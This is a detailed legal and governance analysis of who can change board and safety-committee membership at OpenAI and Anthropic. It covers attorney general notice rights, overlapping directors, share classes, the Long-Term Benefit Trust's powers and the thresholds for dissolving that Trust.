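Under paragraph 19 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the attorney general gets 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the mission in the company's charter, a move of either headquarters out of California, or a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of Class N stock.

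Appointing, removing or adding a company director does not fit any of these. The Foundation would be using its Class N rights, not reducing them. Paragraph 19 does not mention the Foundation's own board. A separate duty in paragraph 11 covers material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority but does not mention changes to its membership.

The hardest case would be if a large investor persuaded all of the Foundation's directors to resign in favour of the investor's candidates. The investor would then in effect control the company, and a court might call that a "change of control", a term the memorandum does not define. But the Foundation would still hold its Class N stock and the company's charter would be the same, so OpenAI would have a good argument that it owed no notice.

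Delaware's notice requirement sounds broader. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the attorney general is to receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". In ordinary English, that phrase might cover replacing most of a board in one week, but probably not adding one director, which companies do routinely without changing how they are governed.

However, the Statement of No Objection may be narrower than that phrase suggests. Not For Private Gain cites the Statement's paragraph 17 alongside California's paragraph 19, and describes both as requiring 21 days' notice of transactions that narrow the Foundation's rights over the company. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes the notice to the two offices in much the same way. On that reading, Delaware would get advance notice of a transaction that reduces the Foundation's powers, but not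 of a change in who exercises them.

| Change | Who decides | Notice to California | Notice to Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing a company director | Foundation's board | No | Probably not |
| Removing a company director | Foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders within the yearly limit | No | Probably not |
| Adding or replacing one Foundation director | Foundation's board | No | Probably not |
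| Replacing most of the Foundation's board at once | Foundation's board | Probably not | Arguable |
| Ending the Foundation's sole right to appoint company directors | The company, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days | Yes |

The California list has another gap. The Foundation's consent right covers harmful changes to both the charter and the bylaws, but paragraph 19(c) mentions only the charter. With the Foundation's consent, the company could therefore amend its bylaws in a way that harms the Foundation without having to notify California under that paragraph.

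If the events of November 2023 happened again, neither duty would clearly apply. The directors could remove a colleague on a Friday and agree to a new board the following Tuesday, and California's attorney general would have no contractual right to advance notice.

### What an attorney general can do after notice

State attorneys general have this role because members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so according to Jennings, she represents everyone. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere, such as the Foundation.

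The Foundation's notice to California under paragraph 19 must include all the material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21 days. The attorney general can ask for more information and hire experts, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable costs. Under a separate paragraph, senior company staff meet the attorney general's office at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation board committee are available twice a year.

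These provisions do not give the attorney general a veto. If the attorney general does nothing, the Foundation can give its consent once the 21 days are over. An attorney general who objects can negotiate or go to court. Disputes about the memorandum's terms go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the attorney general has reserved all other rights, including those under charity law.

In such a lawsuit, the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had broken the agreement or that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, the attorneys general could intervene on these grounds if the Foundation appoints, or fails to remove, company directors who undermine the mission. Such a case would be hard to win at the time of an appointment, because a new director has no record on the board yet and the business judgment rule would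 normally protect the choice. An approver with a consent right could refuse the same candidate without proving anything.

The power to sue can still give an attorney general a lot of leverage in a negotiation. Neither attorney general had a simple veto over the restructuring, yet Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions that the two obtained from OpenAI before agreeing not to object. OpenAI needed legal certainty for a transaction involving many billions of dollars and was prepared to negotiate for about a year to get it. A board appointment gives an attorney general much less leverage, because it takes effect immediately and OpenAI needs nothing from the state to make it.

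California does have one true consent right, which is over ending the memorandum. Paragraph 27 requires both parties' written consent to terminate it, so OpenAI cannot abandon its promises without the attorney general's agreement. Some of those promises limit who can sit on the boards. Most of the company's directors must be independent, and the chair of the Safety and Security Committee must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The attorney general can hold OpenAI to these rules but has no say over the individuals it picks.

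Under paragraph 15, an independent director cannot be an employee or manager, which an outsider can easily check. The director must also have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The rule is less strict than it looks because the company's own board decides whether a director meets this second requirement. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI already counted some directors as independent even though they were connected to it through other organisations.

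### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's power over the company would be a form of outside approval if the Foundation were really outside. But nearly all of its directors also run the company. After the appointments of 2026, the two boards look like this:

- **Both boards:** Bret Taylor (chair of both), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince
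- **The Foundation's board only:** Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano

Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The membership follows from OpenAI's older list of eight Foundation directors and the three appointments announced since. It matches the count of nine shared directors in a reader's comment on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026).

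The company needs the Foundation's approval to amend its governance guidelines. But all nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's board of eleven, so they can approve an amendment there even if the other two members, Kolter and Christiano, object. As Foundation directors, they are legally expected to consider the amendment differently, because in that role they owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public who are meant to benefit. Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether they do.

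To help with this conflict, the memorandum provides for annual training for directors who sit on both boards. The trainers are the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, so an officer of the company would be teaching directors how to be loyal to the body that is supposed to control the company. The training may be good, but it is a modest remedy for a conflict this large.

The Not For Private Gain coalition thought that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep the two roles apart. If they were loyal mainly to the company, the coalition argued, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless". Class N stock would then mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, then considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, might want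 them as a defence against an unwanted takeover bid. The arrangement that protects the mission from investors could therefore also entrench the directors.

The overlap also affects how hard it is to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reported on evidence in Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk, found that the company's October 2025 bylaws required two-thirds of its non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

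Altman is the only executive among the nine company directors, so dismissing him would take the votes of six of the other eight, and any three of them could block it. The new threshold would not have prevented his dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors at the time, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, voted against him.

The Foundation can change the company's directors without outside approval, so it could get round the two-thirds rule that protects the chief executive. If five of the eight directors wanted to dismiss Altman, they would be one vote short on the company's board. But with Kolter's and Christiano's support, they would have seven of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. Unless the Foundation's own rules require a larger majority, they could replace the three directors who disagreed and then dismiss him.

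The Foundation could also use this power against safety. Six of its eleven directors could, without giving a reason, replace a company director who kept opposing risky plans. No one outside the Foundation elects its directors. The settlement requires at least two of them to stay off the company's board, but the Foundation's board chooses those directors too.

### The case for the settlement

OpenAI defends the overlap as deliberate, saying in *Our structure* that the shared directors keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. Two boards with different members could issue conflicting instructions, and a separate Foundation board would know less about the company it was supposed to control. Directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans early and do not have to rely on executives to pass them on.

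OpenAI had also rejected the claim that it was abandoning its charitable purpose. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a lawyer for OpenAI accused a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations of "serious misconceptions" about the company's mission and plans (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

Jennings based her argument on what OpenAI would otherwise have done. OpenAI first proposed removing the nonprofit from oversight of the business, but its final proposal kept the nonprofit in charge. She also secured a rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. She began her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

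Not For Private Gain accepted much of this. It called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. It rated the rule on safety decisions and the Foundation's ability to halt a release above the power to choose directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) again called the mission-only duty the most important concession.

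The coalition also feared that the Foundation's financial interest in the company might bias decisions about releasing models in favour of speed. Besides its 26% stake, the Foundation has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This worry is reasonable for any approver that owns part of the business, and separating the two boards would not remove it.

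The comparison with the first proposal is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out the structure that the settlement replaced, in which a single nonprofit board managed the whole business. The settlement let that board keep choosing its own members and put most of them on a second board as well. It gave the attorneys general better information and enforceable promises about structure, but left the choice of board members almost entirely to the directors.

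### The one-year deadline

The attorneys general required a little more separation between the boards. Kolter was at first the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, and OpenAI had to have a second by 28 October 2026. Whether it has met that requirement depends on how the requirement is worded.

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Its announcement did not mention any outside approval. The appointments did not help meet the deadline.

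Christiano's appointment in September needed approval. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human interests, and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. According to the Foundation, he is a director there but only a non-voting observer at the company. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

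According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. The Foundation appears to meet this requirement with Kolter and Christiano.

Paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum instead requires that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the seven longer-serving directors on both boards must give up their seat on the company's board. OpenAI seemed to read it this way, since it wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. None of the 2026 announcements names a director who is making that change.

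"Current" could also be read more loosely to mean in office when the deadline arrives. Not For Private Gain treated the two states' requirements as equivalent and urged OpenAI to appoint someone new with relevant expertise, which is roughly what OpenAI did. The attorney general could also decide that an independent safety researcher serves the purpose better than reshuffling existing directors would. But the strict reading matters in practice, because moving a sitting director would reduce the number of shared directors from nine to eight, whereas adding Christiano left it at nine.

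Christiano also kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI. His board seat does not mean that the government approved his appointment or has a representative on the board. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he urged outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior" and said that by joining he was not endorsing its safety practices.

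### A possible stock market listing

On the day the restructuring closed, Altman called a public listing "the most likely path" for the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for one, according to the Ukrainian news report *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026). The company could go public in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

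OpenAI could list its shares on a stock exchange without changing the Foundation's rights, and it has not publicly proposed to change them. The Foundation can appoint directors for as long as it holds Class N stock, even if the company's other shares are publicly traded. People who bought those shares would have no vote on new directors, but they could join a two-thirds vote to remove one. Selling new shares to them would reduce the Foundation's percentage and make removal slightly easier.

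OpenAI would probably be a "controlled company", like Anthropic, because one holder chooses all its directors. That would exempt it from the usual requirement to have an independent nominating committee. But OpenAI promised California in paragraph 16 of the memorandum that it would have one, and it would need the attorney general's agreement to be released from that promise.

Investors might also press the Foundation to give up some of its control before or after a listing. An amendment that materially reduced the rights of Class N stock would need the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to California. If the Foundation surrendered the stock without an amendment, the notice requirement would probably still apply, because the surrender would look like a change of control. Nine of the eleven people who would make the decision are also directors of the company seeking the investment.

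## Who must approve board changes at Anthropic?

Nobody outside Anthropic can veto a change to its board, but an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the directors. The Trust elects four of the seven, and the company's seven co-founders effectively control the choice of the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Neither group needs the other's consent, but the founders can dissolve the Trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them, so the Trust's power depends partly on the people it is supposed to check.

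Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which first offered the shares to the public, dates from 26 October, and the company amended it a week later. Some of the rules changed with the listing, so claims about the Trust from 2023 or 2024 may no longer be true.

### How the Trust gained a majority

Anthropic's investors agreed to an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, in 2021. It was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. In 2023 the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trustees hold. The stock lets them elect and remove particular directors, but it has almost no economic value and generally carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

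Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Each step would follow after a set time or once the company had raised enough money. Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it wanted room to correct an experimental design and thought that a young company often works best when few people have a say in running it.

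Under the charter Anthropic had before the listing, the last step, which would give the trustees their majority, was due by 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The directors therefore had some influence over the date. Anthropic had apparently raised more than twice that sum by late 2024, but it did not announce a Trust majority until April 2026. The directors may have been slow to make the determination, or the trustees may have been slow to fill the seats.

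In April, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that Trust appointees now made up a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tried to work out which directors the company was counting. The board had seven members at the time, so a majority required four, but Anthropic had credited the Trust with only two earlier appointments, Jay Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, which made Narasimhan the third.

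Kingston first assumed that the Trust's fourth director was Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined in February, although the announcement had not mentioned the Trust. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. If so, three of the Trust's four directors were outsiders and one helped to run the company. In a dispute with management, those three could have lost four to three. The trustees could have replaced Amodei, but they would have had to do so before the vote.

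Kreps left the board in May. By Kingston's count, that left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, so the Trust's directors could block a proposal but needed at least one shareholder-elected director's vote to pass one. Kingston had seen no timetable for replacing Kreps.

The Trust's entitlement was clearer at the listing. It holds a single Class T share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The board had grown from five seats to seven since the lawyers described it, so a right to elect three directors would no longer have given the Trust a majority. Either the charter adjusts the number of directors the Trust elects as the board grows, or somebody amended the charter.

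### Notice of major decisions

The "protective provisions", as Anthropic first described them, gave the trustees notice but no veto. The earlier charter required only five calendar days' notice for a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes.

The trustees can do more with five days' notice than California's attorney general can do with the 21 days that OpenAI must give, because the trustees can also appoint directors. If they object to a planned merger, they can replace any Class T director who supports it with someone who may not. Four directors can then vote the merger down. This only helps with decisions that need the board's approval, and the new directors would have to reach their own view of the company's interests.

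### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms, so they regularly have to decide whether to keep one another. They must consult the company before each election, but they can go ahead if it objects.

The Trust has often been short of members. Two of the five original members were Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND research institute, and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Matheny left in December 2023, and his seat was still empty when Christiano left in April 2024.

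Only three of the Trust's five seats were filled by August 2026, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, had just left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kingston identified the remaining trustees as Richard Fontaine; Neil Buddy Shah, who has led a global health organisation; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

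With three trustees, two people could choose a majority of Anthropic's directors if the Trust decides by simple majority. A group this small is easier to persuade, and one resignation can change its views.

Cuéllar's move also shows a limit to the trustees' independence. Trustees receive no shares in Anthropic, and Weinberg and Pau put their pay at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. But a trustee who might later want a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Banning trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the Trust would address this with fairly few drawbacks.

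Some critics worry more about expertise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kingston thought foreign policy and the economic effects of AI were well represented among the trustees, but the danger of losing control of AI systems was much less so. Trustees have to judge whether a board candidate would delay a profitable release because of technical evidence that management disputes. This is hard without some knowledge of AI safety, even though trustees do not have to evaluate models themselves.

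### The founders' share

Before the listing, Anthropic's founders had no extra votes. They had sold so much of the company to raise money that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of it. The company now has five classes of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out from the amended prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
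| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Business partners | None, with some legal exceptions |

Class F is a single share. Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use it, and a majority decides, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore choose three of Anthropic's seven directors, even if the other three founders and every public shareholder disagree.

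UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports, citing the prospectus, that the voting rights of Founder LLC and the Trust do not depend on an economic stake and that new shares will not dilute them. The prospectus also warns investors that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or complete a merger the company does not want.

Anthropic justifies Class F by arguing that someone has to protect the mission from investors and that the founders are "distinctly equipped" to do it. The argument has some force, because Class F stops investors who want faster releases from simply buying enough shares to elect a new board, but it protects the founders equally when the investors are right.

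According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic does not need an independent nominating and corporate governance committee because it is a "controlled company", and it uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The committee normally recommends candidates for the board. An independent committee would make little difference to the three seats that the founders control, since Founder LLC can outvote everyone else. The company says its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors.

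### Could the founders outnumber the Trust's directors?

In the earlier example of a trust with a special class of shares, three directors enlarged the board before the trust could gain its majority. At Anthropic, the three directors outside Class T could not normally do this, because the Trust's four directors could outvote them. But Delaware's default rules let a seven-member board act with five directors present, so the three could win a vote by three to two if two of the Trust's directors were absent.

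The founders might instead use their votes as shareholders. If Anthropic's bylaws set the number of directors and a simple majority of votes can amend them, Founder LLC could raise the number from seven to nine on its own. If it could also fill both new seats, the founders would have chosen five of the nine directors and the Trust four. If the charter sets the number, the board would first have to propose an amendment, and the Trust's directors could refuse to do so.

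The founders would gain nothing from this if the charter gives the Trust a majority of the authorised seats. NDTV Profit reports that the Class T directors make up a majority of the board's "authorised seats", which would mean five on a board of nine. But the phrase could also describe the current board, where they hold four of the seven seats.

Vacancies threaten the Trust less, because its remaining directors can by default fill its empty seats, and the trustees could later remove anyone they disliked. A long vacancy would still matter, because with four directors the Trust needs all of their votes.

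### Three ways to change the Trust

While Anthropic was private, its charter, the trust agreement and the other main contracts shared one set of rules for amendments that would materially alter the Trust or its rights. Morley and colleagues describe three routes:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
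- A supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees.

The time limit on agreements with the directors makes sense, because once the trustees could elect most of the board, they would have been asking for consent from people they had chosen and could dismiss.

Anthropic called the supermajority route a "failsafe", arguing that a company rarely gets something this new right at the first attempt. Morley and colleagues add that the route protects shareholders' interests against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats, because by then the company would have more experience with the arrangement and the stakes would be higher.

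The highest reported threshold was 85% of the votes. The lawyers gave no figure for the shareholder vote needed when the trustees agreed to a change. For some changes, the old charter also required the approval of at least three-quarters of the directors, which means six on a board of seven. Any two directors, including two of the Trust's four or two chosen by the founders, could therefore have blocked such a charter amendment even if a supermajority of shareholders wanted it.

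NPR reports a different rule for the listed company, under which dissolving the Trust requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Smaller changes may still have other thresholds.

### How many votes the founders would need

If Founder LLC's votes count towards that majority, the founders already have the 50.1% they need without any other shareholder's support. In that case, only a founder could protect the Trust.

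If only Class A shares count, the founders would, by a rough estimate, need the support of about two-fifths of the other Class A shares. According to prospectus figures in Financial Express, each of the seven founders has between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, or about 1.7 billion in total. These figures include some stock options and other awards, so not all of the shares carry votes yet. The Tech Portal put the company's value at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies roughly 13.3 billion shares. On that basis, the founders have about 13% of all shares, and somewhat more of the Class A votes because Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N shares.

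Employees may have a separate say. thezvi read the filing to mean the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, similarly told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". The employees' votes probably come from Class E shares, which exist for votes on a few special decisions. According to thezvi, how many of these shares an employee holds depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

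The old threshold would have worked very differently. Suppose that Anthropic had kept the 85% rule and counted Class F. The founders' company could still have blocked any amendment alone, because all the other votes come to only 49.9%. To pass one, it would have needed a fraction *f* of the Class A votes large enough to satisfy

50.1 + 49.9*f* = 85

This gives *f* ≈ 0.699, so the founders would have needed about 69.9% of the Class A votes. Their own shares would have supplied some of these, but they would still have needed roughly 65% of everyone else's. If the 85% applied to all outstanding votes, every shareholder who didn't vote would have counted against them.

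Under that rule, investors with just over 30% of the Class A shares could have saved the Trust even if all seven founders wanted to end it. Under the newer rule, as NPR reports it, one founder can save the Trust, but the investors may be unable to. This protects the Trust better against investors who want to abolish it, but less well if the founders agree to end it. Reuters noted that the seven had stayed together for five years after founding the company.

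The trustees could also give up their power. Under the old charter, the Class T shares would exist indefinitely unless the Trust chose to convert them. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar option with its Class N stock.

### What the trust agreement adds

Anthropic's charter governs the Trust's power over the board. A separate trust agreement governs the trustees, and Anthropic had not published it when outsiders first questioned the arrangement. Companies generally have to disclose more when they list on a stock market, and Kingston expected a listing to reveal a good deal about the Trust.

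According to Morley and colleagues, an agreement with the company lets the trustees ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if a request would take clearly unreasonable expense or effort. In a dispute about whether a model was safe to release, management would hold most of the evidence and would presumably be the first to judge whether the trustees were asking for too much. Trustees often attend board meetings, according to Weinberg and Pau, so they should at least know what to ask for.

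The agreement also gives the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders the right to enforce the trustees' duties. It does so because Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim and, unlike an ordinary trust, has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties.

Some critics feared that the right to enforce the trust gave shareholders a hidden means of controlling the trustees. This is probably too pessimistic, because such a right normally only lets its holders make trustees follow the trust's terms. The choice of enforcers is still lopsided, because the trustees are supposed to balance shareholders' interests against those of everyone affected by the company, but the lawyers mention only the company and its shareholders as enforcers. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general can act for the public.

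A clause that let anyone other than the trustees dismiss a trustee would be a more serious gap. Whoever had that power could choose the people who choose the directors, and would not need to change the Class T stock to do so. The shared rules on amendments should make it hard for shareholders to add such a clause, but they would not help if the agreement contained one from the start.

### After the founders leave

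Reuters reports that once most of the founders have gone and their Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. The employees' Class E shares will expire with Class F, according to thezvi.

Public shareholders would then be able to decide, for the first time, who fills the seats that the Trust does not control. Staggered terms would slow them down, and because the Trust would keep its majority, an outside investor who wanted to change Anthropic's direction could win every available seat and still be outvoted. For this reason, thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. It would do so without the founders above it, so it would matter more than it does now who can hold the trustees to account.

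The rule on dissolving the Trust raises the question of which founders must agree. If all seven original founders must agree, one death might make dissolution by that route impossible. If only the founders still at the company must agree, each departure makes agreement easier. Four remaining founders might then be able to dissolve the Trust, which today requires all seven.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock to disappear or pass to someone with no commitment to its mission. It says it did this to "preserve long-term flexibility". The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but this is a modest safeguard because directors of a public benefit corporation can balance that purpose against profit so freely.

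### The dispute over the Trust's power

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, argued early on that the Trust might be powerless because shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and Anthropic had not disclosed the terms. He thought the company had not shown that the Trust could do anything the shareholders disliked. In June, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but raised a similar concern about a supermajority of investors.

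The listing has largely removed the danger, feared earlier, that an activist investor could buy enough shares to reach the supermajority, end the Trust and put in managers who cared only about profit. Google and Amazon, which already owned a lot of the company when that fear arose, hold shares without general voting rights, and nobody can buy enough shares on the stock market to outvote Founder LLC. But the founders themselves can now threaten the Trust.

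The Trust still has power because it can prevail in any dispute that divides the founders. If one of the seven thinks the trustees are right, or merely that abolishing them would look terrible, the Trust survives and keeps its four directors. US presidents similarly use the veto even though Congress can override it with a two-thirds vote in each house, because their opponents are seldom that united.

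Those directors could also dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, unless Anthropic's rules require more than a majority. The trustees would first replace any Class T director unwilling to vote for dismissal, and the new majority would then vote. Founder LLC could keep Dario Amodei on the board as an ordinary director, but it could not reinstate him as chief executive without a vote from one of the Trust's directors.

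The founders would respond by dissolving the Trust. The staff revolt that reversed Sam Altman's dismissal at OpenAI is a discouraging precedent. Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave, and if thezvi and Tallarita are right, the staff have votes that could help remove the Trust.

The founders and employees have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's holding is worth more than $20 billion and the employees' combined equity about $232 billion, according to NPR. Tallarita expected a costly safety decision to lower the share price and lead investors to press the company. If votes do depend on charitable pledges, the employees who have promised to give away the most will have the most influence, which should weaken the personal motive. They would still have an interest in a high share price, because it would make their gifts larger.

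Members of the Trust have spoken well of the company in statements published by Anthropic. When Zach Robinson, one of the first trustees, stepped down, he said its commitment to safety had endured as it grew. Bernanke said on joining that AI's effects "will depend, in part, on the institutions we build around it". Robinson's view carries some weight because he saw the arrangement from the inside, but trustees are unlikely to criticize the company in its own announcements.

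The Trust's actions are better evidence. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre on law and business at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders had helped to delay the release of Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, for several months. He added that the company felt it was ahead of its rivals at the time. The case suggests that the Trust can support management in a cautious decision. A decision that management opposed would test the Trust's independence, but none of the legal experts NPR quotes mentions one.

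In such a dispute, timing could help the trustees. Tallarita's example was a delay of a couple of months for extra tests on a new model, which four directors could order at a single meeting. If the founders then needed votes from employees or public shareholders to dissolve the Trust, collecting them could take weeks, and the tests could be well under way before the trustees lost their power.

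## Who can change the membership of a safety committee?

In most companies, the board can change the membership of a safety committee by an ordinary vote, without asking shareholders or anyone else. OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general restricts who can chair its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) but lets the Foundation's board choose the other members. A rule that protects only the board's membership could therefore leave the committee that reviews model releases unprotected.

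### What Delaware law allows

Section 141(c) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a board create committees, choose their members from among the directors, and give them as much authority as its resolution or the bylaws provide. Companies formed before July 1996 generally need a majority of the whole board to create a committee. At newer companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, a majority of the directors at a valid meeting is enough. The same rules apply to a nonprofit unless its charter provides otherwise. On a board of eleven, such as the OpenAI Foundation's, six directors normally make a quorum, so four votes could be enough to change a committee.

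The Delaware section does not spell out how a board removes a committee member or dissolves a committee. Lawyers generally assume that the power to create a committee includes the power to undo it, and many companies' bylaws confirm this. The California Corporations Code is more explicit, providing that committees "serve at the pleasure of the board". Committees must have at least two members, and each appointment needs a majority of the authorised number of directors. On a board of eleven, that means six votes, rather than the four that can be enough for an ordinary decision when only six directors attend.

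Delaware boards can also name alternates to replace committee members who are absent or disqualified. Suppose two of a committee's three members oppose a release. If one of them is ill and the alternate supports the release, the committee approves it by two votes to one, although its regular membership has not changed.

How easily a board can make these changes depends on where it has written the committee's rules. As with board size, a company with shareholders can best protect those rules in its charter. A contract is less secure, as the trial court's ruling against Moelis's committee terms showed. Delaware has since made such contracts with shareholders easier to defend. The committee cannot add protections to the bylaws itself, because section 141(c) does not let committees amend them.

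A consent right over the removal of directors gives a committee some indirect protection, because committee members must be directors and lose their place on the committee if they lose their board seat. But the board can still take a director off the committee while leaving them on the board.

### OpenAI's committee since 2024

OpenAI announced the SSC on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after the leaders of its team on controlling highly capable AI systems resigned. The committee had four directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior technical staff worked with it. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review safeguards for which he was responsible.

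In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee with the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, who had joined the board the month before, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the US National Security Agency. Altman and Taylor left the committee.

The board set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent, which lets directors act without a meeting if all of them agree. Altman was a director at the time, so he must have agreed to it. The document was not public when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose it in November 2025.

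The September 2024 changes made the committee stronger and more independent. They also took less than four months and needed no outside approval. A later board could put the chief executive back on the committee, also without outside approval.

Kolter still chairs the committee, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). If the other three members from 2024, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also remain, Paul Christiano's arrival in September 2026 brought the committee to five. Those three also sit on the company's board, so they could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

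Christiano's appointment is also a reasonable argument for leaving the choice to the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation's directors chose a public critic with relevant expertise without needing an outsider to make them.

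### What paragraphs 8 to 11 protect

The four paragraphs on the safety committee in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) protect the committee's powers and its chair much better than they protect its other members.

Paragraph 8's mission-only rule for safety and security decisions extends to decisions of the SSC and "any successor committee", so OpenAI could not escape the rule by replacing the SSC with a committee under a different name. But the paragraph does not restrict who can sit on either committee.

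Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC within the nonprofit and gives it the authority described in the September 2024 document. It also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, consistent with earlier practice. OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general the contract and any material amendments, but the attorney general might not see an amendment until the two organisations have agreed to it. Nine people sit on both boards, so the two sides are unlikely to bargain hard.

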